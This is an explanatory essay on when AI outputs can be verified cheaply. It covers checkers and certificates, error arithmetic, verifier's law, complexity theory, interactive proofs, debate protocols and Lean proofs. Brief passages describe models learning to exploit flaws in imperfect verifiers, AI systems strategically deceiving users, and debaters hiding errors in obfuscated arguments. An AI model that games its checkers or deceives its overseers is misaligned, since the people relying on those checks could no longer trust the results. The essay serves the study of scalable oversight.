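# Which AI outputs can be checked cheaply and which cannot

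## Wrappers, checkers and what makes checking cheap

Output checking is one way to get dependable results from an AI system that nobody fully trusts. People leave the system unchanged, test its outputs, and use only those that pass. The idea is older than modern AI. Mathematicians, cryptographers and algorithm designers have long worked with answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm. How well checking works depends on the output. A computer can confirm a finished puzzle in a fraction of a second, but nobody can say whether a new diet is good for people until many of them have followed it for years. Much of what people now want from AI, such as computer programs, advice, research plans and actions on their behalf, falls somewhere in between.

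Suppose a language model is used to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed, and the solver must fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The model may be wrong half the time, for reasons nobody knows. But a program of a few lines can check each grid against these rules and the printed clues, and discard any grid that fails. Whoever receives the remaining grids does not need to trust the model.

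The model, or generator, is the AI system that produces an output. The checker is a program, person or procedure that accepts or rejects the output without trusting the generator. A wrapper is a checker placed between the generator and the world so that people use only accepted outputs. The checker tests whether an output meets the specification, a property that somebody has written down. The specification may differ from the property people want, and that difference is called the specification gap. Leaving out a single test can easily create one. If the Sudoku program did not compare the grid with the clues, it would accept the same memorised grid in reply to every puzzle. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) warn in *Certifying Algorithms* that a sorting checker that confirms only that a list is in order will accept one that has lost half its items.

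A wrapper is appealing because nobody has to understand or redesign the model. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable if verifying it is far easier than generating it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the point to AI agents at work, whose employers need to verify what an agent produced but don't need to know how it works. Safety researchers call the extra burden of making a system behave as intended an alignment tax, and LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance in it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike also includes delay before deployment, and observes that such taxes hinder the adoption of safety techniques. A wrapper seems to avoid most of these burdens, since the model keeps all its abilities and nobody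 retrains it. But it adds others later, because the check has to run on every output and the checker throws away some good ones.

Some outputs carry too little information for a quick check. Suppose a program reports whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. A bare "yes" or "no" is hard to check, because anyone with a fast check could solve the problem quickly by trying both answers and keeping the one that passed. McConnell and colleagues want the program to supply a certificate, which is extra data that lets a checker confirm a property quickly. The certificate for "yes" is the colouring, and for "no" it is a closed loop with an odd number of links, since two colours cannot alternate around such a loop. To check a "no", the user doesn't need to know why every network that can't be coloured this way contains such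 a loop.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted this method after at least two major programs in LEDA, their library of algorithms, turned out to be wrong on release despite extensive testing. One later LEDA program is 280 lines long, and its checker is 26. A checker's acceptance applies only to the answer it checked, and the same program may fail on the next input.

Mathematicians have taken certificates furthest. People or models can write a proof in a proof assistant, which is software that lets a machine check every step. A small part of it, the kernel, decides whether the proof is valid. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares the kernel to the small trusted core of a secure computer system, because faults outside it cannot let a bad proof through. The specification gap remains, because a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm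 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026, groups around the proof assistant Lean vouched for a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and certified the statement as well as the proof.

### Three costs and two errors

A check can be "cheap" in computing time, expert time or the wait for a result. Computing time is often the smallest of these. In all of McConnell and colleagues' examples, the checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of its input. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that AI agents needed to search the web for answers to hard questions and to verify those answers. Verifying took fewer calls on most tasks, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

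Expert time is scarcer. Tracing every claim in an essay, or reading a stranger's code line by line, may take as long as the writing did. Some checks also require waiting, and neither faster computers nor more experts can shorten the wait much if the property being checked is an effect ten years from now.

The checker can also be wrong. A false acceptance is passing an output that lacks the wanted property, and a false rejection is rejecting an output that has it. Because these errors are defined by the wanted property rather than the specification, a checker that tests its specification flawlessly still makes false acceptances if there is a specification gap.

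False rejections mostly just increase the number of attempts needed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the checker rejects a good output, one can generate more until a good one passes. False rejections do harm when there is only one attempt. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined an AI agent that repairs faults in real software, with a language model as checker. With a single attempt per fault, filtering through the checker lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct repairs and nothing replaced them.

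False acceptances do more damage, and the amount depends on how rare good outputs are. Suppose that 1% of a generator's outputs are good, and that the checker rejects 5% of good outputs and accepts 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are good and 9,900 are bad.

| Checker | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 5% in each direction | 95 | 495 | about 16% |
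| False rejection cut to 0.1% | 99.9 | 495 | about 17% |
| False acceptance cut to 0.1% | 95 | 9.9 | about 91% |

If about 1% of outputs are good, then about five in six of the outputs accepted by a checker that is right 95% of the time are bad. If $p$ is the share of good outputs, $t$ the rate at which the checker accepts good ones and $f$ the rate at which it accepts bad ones, the share of accepted outputs that are good is $tp/(tp + f(1-p))$. When $p$ is small, this share depends mostly on $f$.

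More attempts cannot raise the chance of ending up with a good output above the share just given. Under Iyengar's formula, the chance after $N$ independent attempts is that share multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s$ is the probability that the checker accepts any one attempt. With the first checker in the table, the chance is about 15% after fifty attempts and never exceeds 16%. The checker with 0.1% false acceptance has a far higher limit but needs more attempts to approach it, because it accepts only about one output in 95. With that checker, the chance is 37% after fifty attempts and 87% after three hundred.

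Adding checkers can reduce false acceptance. If two independent checkers with 5% error rates both had to accept, false acceptance would drop to 0.25%, and about 78% of accepted outputs would be good. But independence is hard to achieve. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Extra judges can therefore help, but somebody has to measure whether they do on the task in question.

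### Four conditions for a cheap check

A wrapper can rest on a cheap check when four conditions hold:

1. Somebody can write down the wanted property.
2. The evidence for it lies in the output or its certificate.
3. The verdict comes before harm.
4. The checker withstands outputs selected for passing it.

The Sudoku wrapper meets all four, which makes it unusual.

Writing the property down is harder than it sounds, even in computer science. While designing checkers, Mehlhorn and Näher found that some of their own specifications relied on unstated assumptions, such as that every point in a network had at least one link. For other outputs, the difficulty is that people want different things. A program can count the words in a wedding speech, but guests may disagree about whether the speech was good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people disagree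 about which answer is right, no deterministic checker (one that always gives the same verdict on the same output) can be perfectly accurate.

A Sudoku grid meets the evidence condition because it contains everything the checker needs, but a recommendation to hire somebody does not, because its merit depends on facts about that person and the job. A proposed solution to a differential equation also meets the condition, since anyone can substitute it into the equation, regardless of how it was found. Most actions do not. For this reason, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, requires a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave, as well as a verifier and a safety specification. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so the check can miss errors in that model.

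Thalidomide is the standard example of a check that came too late. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, chemists could make the drug before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The eventual check was accurate, but its data came from the people who took the drug. A late check can still improve the next decision, but it cannot act as a wrapper for the first one.

Selection is the least obvious of the four. A checker that catches nearly all ordinary mistakes may still do badly on outputs found by searching for one that passes. Suppose it passes one wrong output in a thousand, and the generator makes a thousand attempts at a problem it cannot solve. The chance that at least one output passes is about 63%, and any that passes will be wrong. A checker that tests exactly the wanted property doesn't have this weakness, because any output that passes has that property.

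For the same reason, error rates measured on one generator do not carry over to another. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that pass, a weak model's are more often wrong. The two findings are consistent because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

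An output is uncheckable if, before people rely on it, there is no affordable check of the wanted property with a known error rate. Without a known error rate, nobody can do the arithmetic in the table above, and an acceptance could mean almost anything. The uncheckable share is the fraction of all valuable AI outputs that are uncheckable, and it can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by number or by value. If a model produces 99 puzzle grids worth a cent each and one piece of uncheckable business advice worth $99, the uncheckable share is 1% by number and about 99% by value.

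### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's July 2025 blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how the effort of checking compares with the effort of solving. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. So is the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also includes BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers may take hundreds of websites to find but far fewer to confirm. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, or following someone else's data-processing program, takes about as long as doing the work oneself. Checking can also take longer than proposing an answer, as with fact-checking an essay or establishing whether people should eat only bison and broccoli.

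Preparation can make a task's output easier to check. Checking a competition mathematics answer is trivial with an answer key, and a thorough set of tests saves people from reading code line by line.

Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its answers can be checked, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. He says these properties help because a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps, each with a clear signal.

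Part of Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, and that nearly all popular ones have the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed or succeeded.

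A related quantity is the generation-verification gap, or how much better a system is at judging outputs than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it for any pairing of generator and verifier, including a model that judges its own work. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) offers a simpler measure, the difference between how often a single answer is right and how often the answer chosen from several candidates is right. If a model gets 40% of questions right at the first attempt and 55% when it picks among eight of its own attempts, the gap is 15 points. That gap is a useful signal for training, but a wrapper that picked answers this way would still return a wrong one 45% of the time.

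Verifier's law is likewise a claim about what people can train AI to do, not about what they can safely accept. A layperson who opens the new website sees that the photographs load but not that the site leaks passwords. Training can work despite a fair amount of random error in the verdicts because it averages over many examples, whereas every bad output that a wrapper accepts goes into use. Answer keys exist for problems that somebody has already solved, so they help the trainer but not a user whose question is still open.

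The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), made a similar claim that November. He said AI can practise a task when the environment can be reset, allows many attempts and automatically rewards each one. A real bank transfer cannot be reset. Training also affects the selection condition, because it favours whatever the checker passes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' flaws. The check that made a task easy to train on would then be less reliable as a wrapper for the trained model.

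## What complexity theory proves about checking and finding

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes precise the idea that answers can be easier to check than to find. It measures how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input, written $n$. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can always answer within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough stand-in for "fast". For many other questions, the best known programs take exponential time, so the work may double each time the input grows by one item.

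The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One example, from Computer Things' *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (2025), is whether some of the numbers in a set add up to zero. If the set is −12, −5, 3, 9, 20 and 31, the certificate could be −12, 3 and 9. The checker confirms that these numbers belong to the set and adds them up. Finding such a group can take far longer, since a set of a hundred numbers has about $10^{30}$ subsets.

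In symbols, a question belongs to NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time checker $V$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is "yes"} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x,w) \text{ accept.}$$

Here $w$ is the certificate and $|w|$ is its length. Every "yes" answer has a certificate that the checker accepts, and the checker accepts no certificate when the true answer is "no". The definition leaves open how to find $w$ and whether "no" answers also have certificates.

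Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most theorists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it. The leading candidates include satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory* point out that evaluating the formula for one choice is quick, while finding a choice that works may take up to $2^n$ tries for $n$ variables. A polynomial-time method for satisfiability would give one for every question in NP.

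### Proving that nothing better exists

Suppose a driver must visit twenty towns and return to the first, and a route planner offers a tour as proof that the trip can be shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Anyone can check this by adding up the tour's twenty distances, so the tour itself is the certificate. If the planner instead reports that no tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, showing one tour, or even a thousand, doesn't prove it, because about 60 million billion others remain. Nobody knows a type of certificate for this second claim that always stays short as the number of towns grows, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

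The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. The two-colouring problem is in both NP and co-NP, since a colouring proves "yes" and a loop of odd length proves "no". With three colours, a colouring still proves "yes", but nobody knows a certificate for "no" that is always short. This matters for AI outputs because asking for the cheapest schedule or the safest design partly means asking for proof that nothing better exists. A checker may easily confirm that a schedule works and what it costs without being able to confirm that it is the cheapest.

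Some optimisation problems do have short certificates of this kind. In linear programming, the goal is to make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible while obeying limits on other weighted sums. Consider maximising $3x+2y$ subject to

$$x+y \le 4, \qquad x \le 3, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

The point $(3,1)$ obeys all the limits and gives $3 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 11$. To prove that no other point does better, double the first limit to get $2x+2y \le 8$, then add the second:

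$$(2x+2y) + x \le 8 + 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 3x+2y \le 11.$$

This holds for every permitted point. The certificate is the point $(3,1)$ together with the multipliers 2 and 1. Other multipliers prove weaker bounds. For example, tripling the first limit gives $3x+3y \le 12$, and since $y$ is not negative, $3x+2y$ is also at most 12. By the strong duality theorem, whenever a linear program has a best value, some set of multipliers proves a bound equal to it.

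The guarantee fails when the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a host wants to invite as many of five people as possible without a quarrel, but any two of them would quarrel, so the most the host can invite is one. If $x_i$ is 1 when person $i$ comes and 0 otherwise, the limits are $x_i + x_j \le 1$ for each of the ten pairs. Adding all ten and dividing by four proves only that the total is at most 2.5. No choice of multipliers does better, because setting every $x_i$ to 1/2 satisfies every limit and gives a total of 2.5. The tour problem also has whole-number variables, since a road is either in the tour or not. Solvers for such problems can still produce certificates for particular inputs, though the certificates may be extremely long.

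### Outputs that are easier to make than to check

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP cannot show that checking is easy in general, because the class contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is finding a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write a program that prints one word and stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

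Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, running forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

Checking is similarly hard whenever a property must hold for all possible inputs. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) studies reductions, which are programs that translate each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. To confirm that a reduction works on one input, a checker compares two answers. Checking every input of a given length adds a "for every" to the question, which puts it one level higher in the hierarchy that theorists use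 to rank such problems. Security has the same form, because a program is secure only if no input lets an attacker in.

Generation is also easier when many outputs are acceptable, because the generator needs only one and can choose one that is simple to make. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes. A generator can make one by multiplying two primes. The only known general way to check whether a large number is a semiprime is to look for its factors, which can be extremely slow. If the generator supplies the two primes as a certificate, however, the check is quick.

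Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a correct written answer can have too many paraphrases to list, which makes checking harder. They compared ways of grading answers to hard competition mathematics problems, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The language model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer, and 0.98 when it only had to compare each answer with a correct one. For other tasks, comparison is harder than checking the answer directly. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a program can quickly look for a loop, but comparing the drawing with a reference would reject most good answers.

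Much of the discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* is about whether the halting example matters in practice. One commenter compares it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose halting is unclear, or demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow. Even a crude rule like "no loops and no recursive calls" accepts many programs that certainly halt.

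A user only needs to check the program in hand. Turing's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular useful program is hard to check. For a yes-or-no question, checking an answer never has to take more computation than finding it, because the checker can always solve the problem again.

These replies work well against the halting example. They turn a wrapper's hard cases into false rejections, which only require further attempts as long as enough useful outputs remain in a form that is easy to check. For example, it is hard to decide whether arbitrary HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless, so many websites let users write only in a restricted format that makes harmful content much harder to include. But another commenter warns that an adversary will look for a harmful output that seems clearly fine, rather than one that looks borderline,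 so nobody will think to reject it.

Other results favour checking. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program's behaviour, such as "this variable is never negative", with checking statements that someone else proposes. They proved that the two tasks are equivalent if the number of possible statements is finite, and that finding is strictly harder if it is infinite. In the finite case, anyone with a checker can find the true statements by trying each one in turn. The result concerns what a computer can do at all, even if it has to try $10^{30}$ statements, so it offers little guidance on how much computation either task takes.

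### Wentworth and Christiano on delegation

The argument about halting is part of a larger one about whether people can safely delegate difficult work to AI. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that cryptography has exceptions to the rule that evaluation is easier than generation. For instance, signing one's name is easier than determining whether a scribble is one's signature. The question for him is whether the rule fails for tasks people care about. He thinks buying a smartphone is more typical, since a shopper can tell which phone they prefer far more easily than they could build one.

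Wentworth thinks consumer goods support the opposite view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to a single belief he attributes to Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy and delegation therefore generally works. If that belief is right, it would be reasonable to hand alignment research to AI systems and check what they produce.

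Wentworth draws his counterevidence from the objects in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or desk chair, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore hours later, and finding the cause takes some investigation. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research delegated to AI to be bad in similarly unnoticed ways, since the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

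Christiano did not reply to the post, but a commenter who shares his view objected that Wentworth argues against "checking is easy" when the claim is that checking is easier than generating. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaws. Christiano had drawn the same distinction in a 2022 exchange with Wentworth, arguing that recognising good work can take effort and still be easier than producing it. Another commenter added that Christiano considers hiring difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at a job.

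Both claims can be true. Suppose it takes 100,000 hours to design a good refrigerator and 1,000 hours to find every important flaw in one. Checking is a hundred times easier than generating, but it still takes more time than any shopper can spend. Christiano's claim helps determine whether delegating work is better than doing it oneself. A wrapper requires the stronger claim that the check is practical to run and that its false acceptances are rare enough for the intended use.

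Wentworth also argues that most real-world problems lie outside NP. He cannot write down a formula that tests whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and he doubts that he could recognise a valid proof that it is, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to judge the proof's assumptions. A commenter replies that this applies the term too broadly. Counting the choices that make a logical formula true is a formally stated problem that is probably outside NP, and an obvious but slow method solves it. "Choose the best refrigerator" has no formal statement, so more computing power would not help. The commenter is right, but Wentworth's practical point still holds. Problems like choosing a refrigerator fail the first condition for an easy check, which is that somebody can write down the wanted property.

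The two men have tried to settle a small part of the dispute by experiment. They disagreed about how much worse one-hose portable air conditioners are than two-hose ones, and used this question to test whether the market sells products with serious flaws that buyers miss. Wentworth published his predictions and his measure in advance. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the second hose helped much less than either of them had predicted, and that the experiment had its own specification gap, because the measure mostly failed to capture what it was meant to.

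A better test would use a sample that neither side had chosen. Researchers could randomly select products or pieces of delegated work, give ordinary checkers a fixed budget, and then pay for a much longer investigation of the same items. If the long investigations kept finding flaws that the buyer would have paid to avoid, Wentworth would be right about affordable checks. If fixing those flaws cost far more than finding them, Christiano's comparison would also hold. Wentworth thinks his view could be tested this way, but that doing so would be expensive because the view makes weak predictions about many things.

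Software allows a clearer test, because someone can settle a dispute about a security hole by carrying out the attack. A commenter on the halting post looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. He asked for cases where an expert would need ten or a hundred hours to recognise the trick. The opposing commenter replied that people would mostly miss such cases even if they were common.

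Wentworth thinks the importance of hard cases matters more than their frequency. If safety depends on even one property that is hard to check, such as whether a system is strategically deceiving its users, he thinks that property becomes the bottleneck, however easily people can check the rest.

### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message that the checker reads without replying. In the 1980s, theorists asked what a checker could learn from a conversation with a powerful but untrusted system, called the prover. The standard example is checking whether two networks are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Such a relabelling is a short certificate that the networks are isomorphic, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that exists for every pair that is not.

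In *Proofs That Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how a prover can convince a checker that two networks are not isomorphic by exchanging messages. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result to the prover. The prover must identify which network it came from.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the checker shuffled. For example, if one network is a line of four points and the other is a star with three points joined to a central one, only the star has a point with three links, however the checker shuffles the labels. If the networks are isomorphic, both produce the same range of shuffled copies, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than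 one in a million.

That error rate holds whatever strategy the prover uses, because no prover can learn to guess a hidden coin toss better than chance. A test suite whose error rate was measured on one generator, by contrast, can do worse on another. The protocol assumes that the coin tosses are random and secret, and that the prover can tell the networks apart.

Theorists call the class of questions with such proofs IP, for "interactive proof", and it turned out to be much larger than they expected. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* how a prover can convince a fast checker of how many assignments of true and false to the variables make a logical formula true. Their method translates the formula into ordinary algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula "$x$ or $y$" becomes $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$,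 which equals 0 when $x$ and $y$ are both 0 and equals 1 in the other three cases. The prover claims that the four values add up to 3. The checker could add four values itself, but a formula with a hundred variables has about $10^{30}$.

1. The prover adds up the cases for $y$ while leaving $x$ as an unknown, and sends the result, $s(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 1$.
2. The checker confirms that $s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3$, as the prover claimed. It then picks a random value for $x$, say 5, for which $s(5) = 6$. The prover must now defend the claim that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 6$.
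3. The prover sends $g(5,y) = 5 - 4y$. The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
4. The checker picks a random value for $y$, say 2. The prover's expression gives $-3$, and the checker computes $g(5,2) = 5 + 2 - 10 = -3$ for itself.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4. It must send an expression whose values at 0 and 1 add to 4, such as $2x+1$. At $x = 5$, this gives 11, while the true value is 6, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last round, the checker computes the value itself and discovers the error. The prover escapes detection only if the checker picks a random value at which the false and true expressions agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks from a million values, the chance of this is at most one in a million per round. Longer formulas produce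 curves that can cross more often, so the checker picks from a larger range. The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable.

This method also provides what was missing in the tour problem, a way to prove that no tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. The claim can be written as a statement about a formula, and the prover then has to show that the number of choices that make the formula true is zero. Adi Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* extended the technique to every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class, PSPACE, includes questions about long chains of moves and replies, such as whether one player can force a win within a set number of moves in many board games. Shamir's theorem also shows that no question outside PSPACE has an interactive proof of this kind.

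The checker's work stays small, but an honest prover may have to add up about $10^{30}$ values to send its first message about a hundred-variable formula. The theorem therefore shows that a fast checker could verify the answer if some system could produce the proof.

### Debate between two AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judges. If one debater claims that a tour is the shortest possible, the other can refute the claim by producing a shorter one, and the judge only has to add up the distances. For a question that involves many moves and replies, such as whether White can force a win, the debaters take turns. The one who claims that White can win plays White, and the other plays Black. The judge sees a single line of play and checks only the final position.

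If both debaters play perfectly, that one line of play is enough, because the debater who is right about the game will win it. A polynomial-time judge can then settle any question in PSPACE, provided that the judge reads the final position correctly and each debater gains from exposing the other's errors.

Supporters of delegation argue that finding a security hole in software is hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy. A commenter on Wentworth's halting post objects that repeatedly finding and fixing holes never proves that none remain. Debate extends the supporters' argument. The judge infers that no flaw remains when the opponent fails to show one, so the inference is only as reliable as the opponent's ability to find flaws.

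Beth Barnes and Christiano described how debate can go wrong in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the error. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing any factor, so the opponent knows that one of the two claims is false but not which. If the opponent challenges the wrong one, the debate moves to a true statement and the judge sides with the false conclusion. Narrowing the search to a single number takes about a thousand halvings, so the opponent has almost no chance of guessing correctly every time.

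In this example, the judge could run the fast test. Most complicated arguments have no such test, and a debater attacking a long, correct argument would also say "one of these steps must be wrong, but I can't say which."

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed part of the problem in 2023 in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only polynomial time. One debater writes out a computation step by step, including any steps that call for human judgement. The opponent follows the same procedure and points to a step it disputes, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with exponentially more computing time.

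The theorem assumes that a step-by-step procedure of manageable length can answer the question, and that the honest debater can carry it out. Human answers may vary at random, but then the procedure's outcome must not change much when their probabilities change slightly. The theorem does not apply if an AI system reaches a correct conclusion by a route that it cannot break into steps a person could judge.

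*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published by the same three researchers in 2025, deals more directly with hidden errors. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

The estimator no longer has to find the error. For the 600-digit number, it can give each half an even chance of containing no factor, while maintaining that exactly one of the halves contains a factor and that the original claim is therefore false. To show that either probability is wrong, the prover would have to know where the factor lies. A prover that doesn't know gains nothing from having hidden the error. Under the theorem, an honest debater can win with computing effort comparable to its opponent's,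 so there is no assurance against an opponent with far greater resources.

It also requires stability: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. Many long arguments lack this property. If a conclusion depends on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 37% likely to be right. Raising each step to 99.99% brings that to about 90%, but an estimator is unlikely to be able to tell 99.9% from 99.99%. A true conclusion may therefore fail to win unless someone finds a more robust argument for it, and nobody has shown how often such arguments exist for important questions.

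### Worst cases and formal properties

Complexity classes describe how a method performs on the hardest inputs of each length. If P and NP differ, no program solves satisfiability quickly on every formula, but programs routinely solve very large formulas that come from engineering. Similarly, the halting theorem does not rule out tools that prove that most of a company's programs halt. Membership in NP also does not guarantee that a check is practical, since a check that takes a number of steps proportional to $n^{20}$ runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use. Somebody has to measure how much work it takes to check the outputs people actually request.

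The error bounds for interactive proofs are also worst-case results, which is an advantage here because they hold for every input and every prover. But they cover only the property in the formal statement. For example, a prover can establish beyond reasonable doubt that no tour in a table of distances is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but the driver will still be late if the table doesn't account for a closed bridge.

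The debate theorems let the procedure consult a human about properties that nobody can formalise. They treat the human as an oracle, a black box whose answers count as correct by definition. If real judges consistently make the same mistake about one kind of step, a debate can follow the rules and still end with the wrong answer.

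## Records of machine-checked proofs and solver certificates

Proof assistants routinely use complete formal proofs as certificates. Solvers for logic, scheduling and routing problems can work similarly if they supply a record of why their answer is right.

People rarely write every step of a formal proof by hand. In Lean, they mostly give commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides" or "argue by induction". A tactic is a program that searches for the missing steps and assembles them into a proof term, a full record of the argument. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, a set of notes from an MIT course, that Lean suits mathematics done with AI because the kernel is small and trusted while the proof terms are not.

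Suppose Lean's library contains a theorem that every whole number divisible by 4 is even, and somebody wants to prove that 12 is even. The proof term applies the theorem to the number 12 and to a proof, $h$, that 4 divides 12. The kernel then does four things:

1. It looks up the theorem's statement, "for every $n$, if 4 divides $n$, then $n$ is even".
2. It puts 12 in place of $n$, which gives "if 4 divides 12, then 12 is even".
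3. It works out what $h$ proves and confirms that this is the same as "4 divides 12".
4. It concludes "12 is even" and compares this with the statement the author claimed to prove.

If $h$ proved only that 3 divides 12, the third step would fail and the kernel would reject the proof. That step is the hardest to program, because two expressions can look different and mean the same thing. If $h$ were about $3 \times 4$ rather than 12, for example, the kernel would have to calculate before comparing. Kernels use shortcuts to keep such calculations fast, and each shortcut adds code that may contain a bug.

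Anyone can write another kernel for the same rules. Lean (2026) lists a reference kernel written in C++, nanoda in Rust, lean4lean in Lean itself, and several more. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written $\zeta$, which turns one complex number into another. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The inputs at which the function equals zero govern how far the count of prime numbers strays from the best simple estimate. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof. It says in effect that

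$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the real part of } s \text{ is } \tfrac12.$$

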